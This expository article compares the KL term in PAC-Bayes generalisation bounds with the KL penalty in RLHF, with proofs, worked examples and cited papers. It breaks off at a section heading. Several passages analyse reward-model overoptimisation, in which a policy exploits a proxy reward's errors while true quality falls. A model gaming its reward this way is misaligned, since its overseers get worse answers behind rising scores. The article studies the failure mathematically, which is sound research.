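# The KL term in PAC-Bayes bounds and the KL penalty in RLHF: what each one guarantees

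## Background: reward models, reference policies and generalisation bounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model's outputs move away from what it would have written before this stage of training. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. As of 2026, most RLHF implementations use this penalty, according to *Regularization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF.

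PAC-Bayes theory is a branch of statistical learning theory, which studies what we can infer from a finite sample about cases outside it. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-Bayes bound limits, with a stated probability, how much worse a learned predictor does on new cases than on the sample it learned from. The bound loosens as the learner moves away from a distribution fixed before it saw the data, and a KL divergence again measures how far it has moved.

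Both fields therefore penalise KL divergence from a starting distribution. In PAC-Bayes, the KL term is part of a generalisation guarantee. Does the same guarantee, or something close to it, cover a language model trained with the KL penalty? The shared vocabulary makes that inference look easy. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the starting model in RLHF as a "language prior", and "prior" is also the PAC-Bayes name for the starting distribution. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply PAC-Bayes tools to RLHF directly, though their bound has a separate term for the reward model's mistakes alongside the terms for limited samples. The KL penalty became popular before its purpose was clear. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) described its motivation as still "not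 widely understood".

### KL divergence

Take two probability distributions, A and B, over the same set of outcomes. The KL divergence of A from B is

KL(A‖B) = Σ A(y) · log [A(y) / B(y)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. In words: draw an outcome from A, take the logarithm of how much likelier A makes it than B does, and average over many draws. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

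Suppose a user asks a language model why the sky is blue, and the model has only three possible responses. Training changes how often it gives each one.

| Response | Probability before (B) | Probability after (A) | log(A/B) | A · log(A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line answer | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.916 | −0.183 |
| Short explanation | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.288 | −0.086 |
| Long, confident essay | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.609 | 0.805 |

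The last column adds up to about 0.54 nats. Nearly all of it comes from the essay, which the model now writes five times as often as before. A model that always wrote the essay would have a KL divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.30 nats, from the starting distribution, which is the largest possible for any distribution over these three responses.

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if A gives some probability to an outcome that B rules out. It also depends on the order of its arguments, so swapping A and B in the example gives 0.41 nats instead of 0.54. It is therefore not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, although Lambert notes that people in the field often call it "KL distance".

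### From human comparisons to a trained policy

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a distribution over responses y for each prompt x. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) treats this distribution as a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The policy is usually written π, and π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x.

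*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the RLHF pipeline in the form that most later descriptions follow. The researchers began with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict text from the internet. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Reinforcement learning starts from this supervised model, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy, π_ref, from which the KL penalty measures divergence.

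The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the pairwise comparisons from these rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training adjusts the model so that the difference between two responses' numbers matches the log odds that a person prefers the first to the second. The fit depends only on differences, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Most of the ranked responses came from the supervised models, so the reward model learned mainly from the kind of text the reference policy produces.

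In the last step the policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of responses that score well. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

r̂ is the proxy reward, the number that the reward model returns. E is the average over prompts x from the training set and responses y that the policy π writes to them. KL(π‖π_ref), or "policy KL" for short, is the divergence of the policy's responses from those of the reference policy, again averaged over prompts. The developers choose the positive coefficient β, which is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of policy KL. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the shift in the sky example is about 0.05 units of reward, so the shift improves the objective only if it raises the average score by more than that.

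The KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, which is impractical to compute, but it can be estimated from samples. Lambert explains that one can sample a response from the policy and subtract the log-probability the reference policy assigns to it from the log-probability the policy assigns. Averaging this difference over many responses gives an estimate of the KL divergence. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations often spread the penalty over the tokens of a response, while the reward model usually gives a single score at the end.

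Some papers limit the policy KL instead of penalising it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies the policy with the highest average proxy reward among those whose policy KL is at most K nats.

### True reward and overoptimisation

The proxy reward stands in for the true reward, r*, which is the response quality that the designers care about, whether or not anyone can observe it. Aouad and colleagues call r* the "gold" reward. In their formulation, nobody observes it, and the training procedure has access only to comparisons that depend on it.

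Designers partly choose what counts as the true reward, r*, and that choice determines what counts as an error. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted summaries of online posts that were as good as possible by the researchers' own judgement. They could not compare enough summaries themselves, so they hired labellers and trained them to agree with that judgement. They then used a reward model in place of the labellers. If r* means the labellers' verdict, only the reward model's mistakes in predicting that verdict count as errors, but if r* means what the researchers wanted, the labellers' own lapses count too. Ouyang and colleagues state explicitly that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to broader human values.

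A policy trained against a proxy can end up with a better score and worse answers. Suppose the reward model scores the three responses about the sky 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, in the order of the table, and their true rewards are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. The essay gets the highest score but misleads the reader. The shift in probabilities raises the average proxy reward from 0.57 to 0.74 but lowers the average true reward from 0.64 to 0.52. At β = 0.1 the penalty offsets only about 0.05 of the gain in score, so the shift still increases the objective. With β above roughly 0.32, the shift would have lowered the objective, but a developer who sees only the proxy scores cannot tell that a larger β was needed.

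In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the term overoptimisation for cases where the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. They connect it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Since the true reward normally can't be observed, they use a large reward model in place of human judges, train smaller reward models on its labels, and track both scores as training proceeds.

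Overoptimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, the failure that most of learning theory is about. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes them by whether training and evaluation use the same measure of success. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task, under the same measure. An overoptimised model gets better at earning the proxy reward, on fresh prompts as well as old ones, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Testing on new prompts therefore exposes overfitting, but it doesn't expose overoptimisation if the same reward model scores the test.

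### Generalisation bounds and what PAC-Bayes adds

A generalisation bound limits overfitting. A spam filter might misclassify 5% of the emails in its training sample, but its owner cares about the error rate on future emails, which nobody can compute because those emails have not arrived. Such a bound guarantees that, with high probability over the draw of the sample, the future error rate exceeds the sample error rate by no more than a certain amount. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives an example in which the error rate is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99, and calls this a numerical certificate.

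This amount depends on how the filter was chosen. For a single filter fixed before the sample is drawn, it is small and shrinks as the sample grows. But learning means picking a filter because it did well on the sample, and among many candidates a few will do well by luck, so the bound has to allow for that luck. With finitely many candidates, the allowance grows with the logarithm of their number, which Alquier describes as the result of having to learn which candidate is best.

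Counting candidates does not work for a neural network, whose weights can take a continuum of values. PAC-Bayes covers such cases by working with distributions over hypotheses, a hypothesis being one candidate predictor, such as one complete setting of the weights. The learner fixes a distribution P, the prior, before seeing the sample. After seeing the sample it may choose any other distribution Q, the posterior, and make predictions by drawing a hypothesis from Q. In place of the logarithm of a count, the bound contains KL(Q‖P), the PAC-Bayes KL, and the resulting charge falls as the sample grows. A learner that strays far from P to fit its data gets a weaker guarantee than one that finds a good fit nearby. (Alquier writes the prior as π, the letter that RLHF papers use for the policy.)

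Despite their names, the prior P need not express anyone's beliefs, and the posterior Q need not come from Bayes' rule. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) points out that the bounds apply to any learning algorithm that returns a distribution over hypotheses, and that they hold for all posteriors at once. The paper also uses rewards, whereas most of the literature uses errors, so the guarantee becomes a lower bound on expected reward, the form that would be of interest for RLHF.

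A standard PAC-Bayes bound assumes that the learner can see the real outcome for each case in its sample. The owner of the spam filter, for example, knows which of the sampled emails were spam. In RLHF, the policy's sample consists of responses scored by the reward model, and even an exact average of those scores can differ from the responses' actual average quality.

### Noisy scales and miscalibrated scales

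Suppose a shop weighs a parcel a hundred times on a noisy scale that sometimes reads a little high and sometimes a little low. The average reading comes close to the true weight. The remaining gap is sampling error, the difference between the average over a finite random sample and the average over the whole population, and it shrinks as the sample grows. But if a miscalibrated scale adds two kilograms to every reading, the average is still two kilograms too high after a million weighings.

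The cause of the scale's miscalibration also matters. Suppose a technician places a 20-kilogram test weight on the scale, takes five noisy readings, sets the dial by their average and seals it. If those readings happened to run low, the scale will read high on every parcel. For the shop this is a fixed error, because nothing that happens during weighing changes it. But it came from chance in a small sample, and five hundred readings would probably have given a better setting. Suppose instead that the test weight is stamped "20 kg" but weighs 19. This produces a systematic error, meaning one that no amount of further data of the same kind would remove, so five hundred readings would lead the technician to the same wrong setting as five.

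The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines systematic error slightly differently, as the part of an error that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement. By that definition, both of the sealed scale's faults are systematic, because the shop repeats the weighing but never the calibration. Developers can repeat a reward model's calibration by collecting more comparisons and training the model again, so for reward models it is worth reserving "systematic" for errors like the one from the mis-stamped weight.

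The reward model corresponds to the sealed scale. Developers train it on a finite set of comparisons, freeze it, and then train the policy against it. Some of its errors arise by chance from which comparisons were sampled. Others come from the labellers. If they tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, more comparisons from the same labellers will repeat that preference. All these errors stay the same while the policy trains. Scoring more responses gives a more precise average of r̂ but does not change the gap between r̂ and r*. Some developers pause to gather new comparisons and retrain the reward model, as Ziegler and colleagues did in part of their work. The errors then stay the same only until the next retraining.

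Adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policy the RLHF objective favours, just as a scale that adds two kilograms to every parcel still shows which one is heaviest. The harmful errors are those that differ from one response to another, because training then pushes the policy toward responses whose rewards are too high.

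## What the KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound pays for

Suppose someone writes 485 million spam filters that label emails at random and tests them all on the same 10,000 emails. Each filter has a true error rate of 50%, and most score close to that on the test, but with so many filters, the best one gets only about 47% of the emails wrong. This three-point gap comes entirely from choosing the best-scoring filter after seeing the results, since the emails are typical and correctly marked.

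The KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound accounts for this kind of luck. If the prior P gives all 485 million filters equal probability, and the posterior Q puts all its probability on the winner, then KL(Q‖P) is the logarithm of 485 million. That is about 20 nats, or 29 bits, the information in 29 answers to yes-or-no questions. More generally, Alquier shows that when Q puts all its probability on a single hypothesis, the KL term is log(1/p), where p is the probability P gave that hypothesis beforehand. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, describes KL(Q‖P) as the information gained in moving from P to Q, which the learner normally extracts from the sample. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, starts from a simpler result of the same kind, that a rule does nearly as well on new cases as on its training sample if the number of bits needed to write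 the rule down is small compared with the sample size.

### The bound

Let h be a hypothesis whose loss on one case is a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a misclassified email and 0 for a correctly classified one. The sample loss L̂(h) is the average loss over the n cases in the sample, and the true loss L(h) is the average over the whole population. "True" has a weaker sense here than in "true reward", because L(h) averages whatever loss the learner measured, whether or not that was the right thing to measure. L̂(Q) and L(Q) are the averages of L̂(h) and L(h) over hypotheses h drawn from Q.

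Fix a prior P and a failure probability δ, and draw n independent cases, with n at least 8. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every posterior Q at once:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n) ).

*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) traces the square-root bound to McAllester in 1999, and a tighter version to Langford and Seeger in 2001 and 2002. The term ln(2√n/δ) comes from Maurer's note, which the paper cites in its 2004 version.

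With δ = 0.05, the square root takes these values:

| KL(Q‖P) in nats | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| 200 | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| 2,000 | 0.317 | 0.032 |
| 20,000 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

For the lucky spam filter, KL is 20 nats and n is 10,000, so the upper bound on its true error rate is 47% plus 3.8%, or about 51%. The bound holds, since the true rate is 50%. With the same KL and a hundred times as many emails, the 3.8% allowance falls to 0.4%. With 20,000 nats and 10,000 emails, the bound exceeds 100%, so it is vacuous.

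### The proof, step by step

The proof starts with a single hypothesis h, chosen before anyone draws the sample. Write Δ(h) = L(h) − L̂(h) for its gap. The errors on independent cases partly cancel, so the gap is typically no bigger than about 1/(2√n), and 2nΔ(h)² is typically a half or less, however large n is. The proof needs a slightly stronger fact, that very large values of 2nΔ(h)² are rare enough for its exponential to have a modest average. Maurer proves that, for n of at least 8,

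E_S[ exp(n · kl(L̂(h), L(h))) ] ≤ 2√n.

Here E_S is the average over all the samples one might draw, and kl(p, q) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that kl(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)². It follows that

E_S[ exp(2nΔ(h)²) ] ≤ 2√n.

This covers one hypothesis that nobody chose for its results. To reach a Q that depends on the results, the proof uses the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. For any function φ of the hypothesis for which the right-hand side is finite, and any Q,

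E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^φ].

This is a change of measure: it bounds an average under Q by an average under P, plus a charge for the distance between them. The derivation is short. Reweight P by e^φ to get a new distribution, P_φ(h) = P(h)e^φ(h) / E_P[e^φ]. Writing out the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(Q‖P_φ) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[φ] + ln E_P[e^φ].

The left side is never negative, and rearranging gives the inequality. The two sides are equal when Q is the reweighted distribution P_φ.

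Now choose φ(h) = 2nΔ(h)². The inequality becomes

2n · E_Q[Δ²] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(2nΔ²)].

The last term depends only on the prior and the sample, not on Q, so bounding it once bounds the gap for every Q simultaneously.

To control E_P[exp(2nΔ²)], we average it over possible samples, then swap the order of the two averages so that we average over samples for each fixed h before averaging over P. The average over samples is at most 2√n for every h, so the overall average is too. The swap is where the proof uses the independence of P from the sample. If P changed with the sample, we could not hold h fixed while averaging over samples, and the bound for a single hypothesis would no longer apply.

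By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, E_P[exp(2nΔ²)] is at most 2√n/δ on the one sample the learner has. Maurer identifies the use of Markov's inequality as the loosest step in the proof.

Finally, Jensen's inequality implies that the square of an average is no larger than the average of the squares, so (L(Q) − L̂(Q))² ≤ E_Q[Δ²]. Putting the pieces together,

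2n · (L(Q) − L̂(Q))² ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).

Dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the bound.

### Where the sample size comes from

The 2n that divides the KL term at the end of the proof is the 2n that multiplied the squared gap in φ. The proof works with that factor only because chance errors cancel as the sample grows. Suppose instead that a fault made every recorded loss 0.1 too low, and let Δ be the gap between the correct population loss and the recorded average. Δ would stay near 0.1 at any sample size. Then 2nΔ² would be about 200 at n = 10,000 and about 20,000 at n = 1,000,000. Its exponential would be far larger than 2√n, so the proof would fail at the first step. Dividing KL by n is therefore justified only for errors that average out over the sample, not for errors that every case shares.

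The other n, inside the logarithm, matters much less. Before Maurer's note, the corresponding term was ln(2n/δ), divided by n − 1. He calculates that at n = 10,000 the improvement lowers a bound's failure probability from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000 without loosening the bound. He also proves that for losses of exactly 0 or 1 the exponential average is at least √n (unless the loss never varies), so removing the term altogether would require a different kind of proof.

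The square root loosens the bound more than the logarithm does. Choosing φ = n · kl(L̂(h), L(h)) and skipping Pinsker's inequality gives Maurer's own version of the theorem, which limits kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)) to [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n. With a KL term of 20 nats, 10,000 cases and a sample loss of 5%, the square-root bound limits the true loss to 8.8%, and Maurer's version limits it to 6.8%. If the sample loss is zero, the limits are 3.8% and 0.28%. Rivasplata and colleagues show that many of the well-known PAC-Bayes bounds come from the same argument with different choices of φ, each of which requires its own bound on the exponential average.

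### What the prior may depend on

The swap of averages fails if the learner chooses P by looking at the sample. Suppose the owner of the 485 million random filters runs the test, finds the winner, and then declares a "prior" that puts all its probability on that filter. KL(Q‖P) is then zero, and the formula gives a true error rate of at most 47% plus 2%, or 49%. This bound is false because the winner still did well by luck, and the formula no longer allows for that.

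As Dziugaite and Roy point out in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), the prior may depend on the distribution that the data come from, but not on the sample itself. A learner can also split the data, train the prior on one part and evaluate the bound on the rest. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives the resulting formula, in which n counts only the cases in the second part. Splitting therefore leaves fewer cases for the bound but produces a prior closer to the eventual posterior. Dziugaite and Roy instead let the prior use the whole sample, provided that no single case can influence it much. They make this condition precise with differential privacy, which limits how much changing one case can alter the probabilities of a procedure's outputs. The bound then contains extra terms for the influence that remains.

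For neural networks, the choice of prior often determines whether the bound is useful. Alquier considers a small network with about a million weights, each either +1 or −1, trained on 10,000 images. If every setting of the weights has equal prior probability, the KL term for any single setting is about 693,000 nats. The square-root term in the bound is then about 5.9, which makes the bound vacuous, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. (Alquier prints 13.58, which is also vacuous.) In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks, on a standard set of handwritten-digit images, by centring the prior on the random weights from which training started. By Alquier's account, their bounds on the error rate were between 0.16 and 0.22, and the actual rate was around 0.03. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later split the sample, trained the prior on one part, and obtained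 a bound of 0.0279 for a network with a test error of about 0.02. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) gives a case where the bound is vacuous even with the best prior that ignores the sample, but non-vacuous with a prior that uses part of the data.

The proof does not require the prior to be accurate, or even sensible. A poor prior puts little probability on the hypotheses that turn out to fit, so KL(Q‖P) is large and the bound is loose, but it still holds. The conclusions of ordinary Bayesian inference, by contrast, depend on the prior being roughly right. Milani Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári (2012), in *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared the PAC-Bayesian and Bayesian approaches on a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a mountain. They first estimated the expected future reward from each state and centred a prior on those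 estimates. Then they altered the problem, collected 100 short runs, and used a PAC-Bayes bound to decide how much weight to give the prior.

When the altered problem resembled the original, the bound favoured giving the prior full weight, and the average error was 1.03, compared with 2.35 using the new data alone. When a changed reward made the prior misleading, standard Bayesian inference had an error of 2.38. The bound favoured a weight of about 0.06 on the prior, which gave an error of 0.07, close to the 0.03 from the new data alone.

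### The Gibbs posterior

Since the bound holds for every Q, a learner can look for the Q that makes it smallest. This is easiest with a linear version of the bound due to Catoni, which Alquier derives by the same steps with φ(h) = λΔ(h), where λ is a positive number that the learner fixes in advance. For a single hypothesis, Hoeffding's inequality limits the average of e^φ over samples to exp(λ²/(8n)). The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

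L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] / λ.

Only L̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P)/λ depend on Q. The case of equality in the Donsker-Varadhan inequality shows which Q minimises their sum:

Q_λ(h) = P(h)e^(−λL̂(h)) / E_P[e^(−λL̂)].

This is the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by a factor that shrinks exponentially with its sample loss. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective has the same form, with responses in place of hypotheses. λ is an inverse temperature, a term from statistical physics. The posterior stays close to the prior when λ is low and concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest sample loss when λ is high. If two filters have equal prior probability and sample error rates of 5% and 6%, the one with the lower error rate gets 2.7 times the posterior probability of the other at λ = 100 and roughly 770,000 times as much at λ = 1,356.

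The bound indicates how fast λ should grow. Raising λ reduces the charge for KL but increases the term λ/(8n), and the best balance is at

λ = √( 8n · [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] ).

For a KL of 20 nats and δ = 0.05, the balancing λ is about 1,356 at n = 10,000 and about 13,560 at n = 1,000,000. The allowance for luck is then 0.034 for the smaller sample and 0.0034 for the larger. If the learner kept λ at 1,356 as the sample grew to a million, the allowance would be 0.017, because the KL term, KL(Q‖P)/λ, would not shrink. In the linear form, this term falls with more data only if the learner raises λ, so a larger sample normally goes with a higher inverse temperature and a posterior that follows the data more closely.

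The learner must fix λ before seeing the data, but the best λ depends on KL(Q‖P), which the learner finds out only afterwards. The usual remedy is to list K candidate values in advance and replace ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ), so that the bound holds whichever value the learner chooses. Catoni's monograph, *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), extends this to an infinite list by giving each value its own share of the failure probability. *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) instead divides the possible values of the KL divergence into ranges and chooses a λ for each, which gives a bound that shrinks at the same rate as if one could set λ with hindsight. Alquier warns that because λ shapes the Gibbs posterior as well as the bound, a λ that minimises a loose bound will probably give poor predictions.

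### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies to the average loss over hypotheses drawn from Q. Using a single hypothesis h drawn from Q for every case requires a variant, which Alquier also proves for the linear form. This variant replaces KL(Q‖P) with ln[Q(h)/P(h)], and its failure probability covers both the random draw of h and the random sample.

Independence between cases is convenient but not essential. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses actions and sees the reward only for the action it took, so later data can depend on earlier data. Flynn and colleagues describe bounds that still hold in this setting. The bounds use reward estimates whose error averages zero at every step, given everything that came before. The proof relies on these errors canceling over time, which they do even when the cases depend on each other.

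The bound covers future cases only if they come from the same population as the sample. A bound computed on this year's email gives no guarantee for next year's if spammers change their methods. KL(Q‖P) does not account for such a change, because it only compares two distributions over filters. Even when it is zero, the filter can fail completely on a new kind of spam.

The bound also applies only to the loss the learner recorded. If the person who labels the sample marks every newsletter as spam, the bound limits how often the filter will disagree with that person in future. Readers who want their newsletters may find the filter much worse than the bound suggests. If the loss they care about is higher than the recorded loss by an amount b, averaged over Q and the population, a valid bound on their loss must add b to the right-hand side, and no term in the PAC-Bayes bound estimates b.

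## What the KL penalty in RLHF limits

In RLHF, the average overestimate, E_π[r̂ − r*], is the amount by which the proxy reward exceeds the true reward, averaged over the policy's responses. It corresponds to the gap between a recorded loss and the loss people care about. The KL penalty limits how much this overestimate can grow during training, but the limit doesn't depend on the size of any sample.

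### The policy that maximises the objective

For a given prompt x, the distribution over responses that maximises the RLHF objective has a simple formula:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the average of exp(r̂/β) under the reference policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this is the optimum, take any policy π and write out KL(π‖π_β) using the formula. Rearranging gives

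E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π_β).

The left side is the RLHF objective for this prompt. The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second is zero when π equals π_β and negative otherwise. π_β has the same form as the Gibbs posterior, with r̂ in place of the negative sample loss and 1/β in place of λ.

In the example of the three responses about the sky, the optimal policies are as follows.

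| β | One-line answer | Short explanation | Essay | Policy KL | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.415 | 0.448 | 0.137 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.236 | 0.514 | 0.250 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.344 | 0.635 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

Mild reweighting helps because the short explanation scores higher than the one-line answer on both scales. Stronger reweighting moves most of the probability to the essay, which the reward model scores too highly.

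The coefficient β also limits the policy KL. The reference policy has zero penalty, so for the optimal policy π_β to do at least as well, its gain in proxy reward must be at least β · KL. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the gain is at most 1, so the KL is at most 1/β. With β = 0.05, the KL from the reference is at most 20 nats.

### The reward function as evidence

Bayes' rule also multiplies a prior by a factor and rescales the result. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula for π_β this way, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r̂/β) as the evidence, and π_β as the posterior. If β = 1 and r̂ is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the distribution of texts the reference policy would write, given that the text is inoffensive. Training with a KL penalty amounts to variational inference,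 which searches the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior.

In ordinary Bayesian inference, each new observation contributes another factor to the posterior, so a large sample can outweigh the prior. The formula for π_β uses the reward function as evidence instead of observations. The reward function is fixed before the policy starts training, and the developer sets its weight by choosing β. Training on ten times as many prompts may bring the network closer to π_β, but it doesn't change π_β itself.

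The formula also gives a mistaken reward the same weight as a correct one. The reward model overrates the essay by 0.6, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the essay's weight by e⁶, or about 400, just as a real advantage of 0.6 would. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways to fail: the target distribution may not capture what people want, or the trained network may not come close enough to the target. Errors in the reward model cause the first failure. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, and acknowledge that it is always a proxy.

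On this interpretation, the KL penalty has a purpose unrelated to errors in the reward model. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and consider it a fault even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because they want a language model to keep a varied distribution of outputs. One could reply that developers who want variety should reward it directly, and Korbak and colleagues concede that in tasks such as translation there is a case for caring only about the best output. Still, if their argument is right, the KL penalty would be worth keeping even with a perfect reward model. By contrast, for any fixed KL, the KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound goes to zero as the sample grows.

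The Bayesian interpretation is little help in choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. The PAC-Bayes bound has a term for chance errors that helps in choosing λ, but the RLHF objective has no corresponding term for the reward model's errors.

### How large the overestimate can become

Let e = r̂ − r* be the reward model's error on a response, and let m be its average under the reference policy. Suppose that e has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Precisely, for every λ > 0,

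ln E_{π_ref}[exp(λ(e − m))] ≤ λ²σ²/2.

The Donsker-Varadhan inequality, used above to prove the PAC-Bayes bound, holds for any two distributions. With φ = λe, the policy in place of Q and the reference policy in place of P, it gives

λ · E_π[e] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + λm + λ²σ²/2.

Dividing by λ leaves m + KL/λ + λσ²/2 on the right. This is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where it becomes

E_π[r̂ − r*] ≤ m + σ√(2 · KL(π‖π_ref)).

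The same argument covers many prompts at once if m, σ and the KL are taken over prompts and responses together and the prompts come from the same distribution throughout.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this kind of inequality for the reward. If the reward has Gaussian-like tails of scale σ under the reference policy, its average under any other policy differs from its average under the reference by at most σ√(2·KL). The proof also works for the error, or any other function of the response, if it has such tails. If the error has heavier tails, its average can grow faster with the KL than this bound.

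In the sky example, the errors are −0.1, −0.2 and 0.6, and m is −0.07. The errors span an interval of width 0.8, and any quantity confined to such an interval satisfies the tail condition with σ = 0.4. For the policy with β = 0.1, the bound limits the average overestimate to 0.51, and the actual average is 0.31.

A Gaussian error can reach the bound. Suppose every response has the same true reward, so the scores differ only because of errors. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(e/β). For a Gaussian error, this moves the mean from m to m + σ²/β without changing the spread, and the policy KL is σ²/(2β²). Putting that KL into the bound gives m + σ²/β, which equals the average overestimate, so no tighter bound can hold for all errors that meet the tail condition.

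True rewards usually differ between responses too, so part of the shift is a real improvement. If the true reward is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ and is independent of the error, then for the same policy KL, the overestimate and the average true reward each rise by about 71% of σ√(2·KL).

The KL penalty limits how far any average can move, whether the change comes from real improvement or from exploited errors. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds the gain in true reward over the reference policy by the square root of the KL. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed a bound of this kind, because the bound depends only on the reward's tails under the reference policy.

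### Why the number of prompts does not matter

Suppose m = 0, σ = 0.1 and the policy KL is 20 nats. The average overestimate can then be as large as 0.1 × √40, or about 0.63, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. A policy with an average proxy reward of 0.9 could have an average true reward of only 0.27. This limit does not depend on the number of training prompts, whereas the PAC-Bayes allowance for the same 20 nats fell from 0.038 with 10,000 cases to 0.004 with a million.

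The two calculations are closely related. An average of n independent losses between 0 and 1 has a chance error with Gaussian-like tails of scale 1/(2√n). Substituting this scale for σ turns σ√(2·KL) into √(KL/(2n)), which is the PAC-Bayes complexity term without its logarithmic part. In PAC-Bayes the scale of the error shrinks as the sample grows, whereas in RLHF the reward model fixes it before the policy starts training. A σ of 0.1 matches the chance error in an average over only 25 cases, and adding prompts does not reduce it.

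Mroueh shows that if a developer draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, the resulting policy has a KL of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, under mild conditions. For 485 million responses, this is about 19 nats, close to the KL of about 20 nats for selecting the best of 485 million random spam filters. The owner of the filters can make every filter's score more reliable by testing them on more emails, but scoring a response again with the same reward model returns the same number. With σ = 0.1, the winning response's score could be 0.62 too high on average.

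The RLHF bound also has no probability of failure. For any given pair of policies and pair of reward functions, it holds for every λ, so a developer can choose λ after measuring the KL, unlike in PAC-Bayes. However, the bound contains m and σ, which depend on the unobserved true reward. A PAC-Bayes learner can use the independence of the cases to estimate how large chance errors are likely to be, but independence doesn't help an RLHF developer determine how wrong the reward model is.

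Sampling error matters when developers estimate average rewards from a finite number of responses. Mroueh gives a version of the inequality for averages over samples from the optimal policy and the reference policy. It adds a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows if the confidence level stays the same. The term σ√(2·KL) does not depend on how many responses the developer scores.

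### Overfitting and generalisation in papers about RLHF

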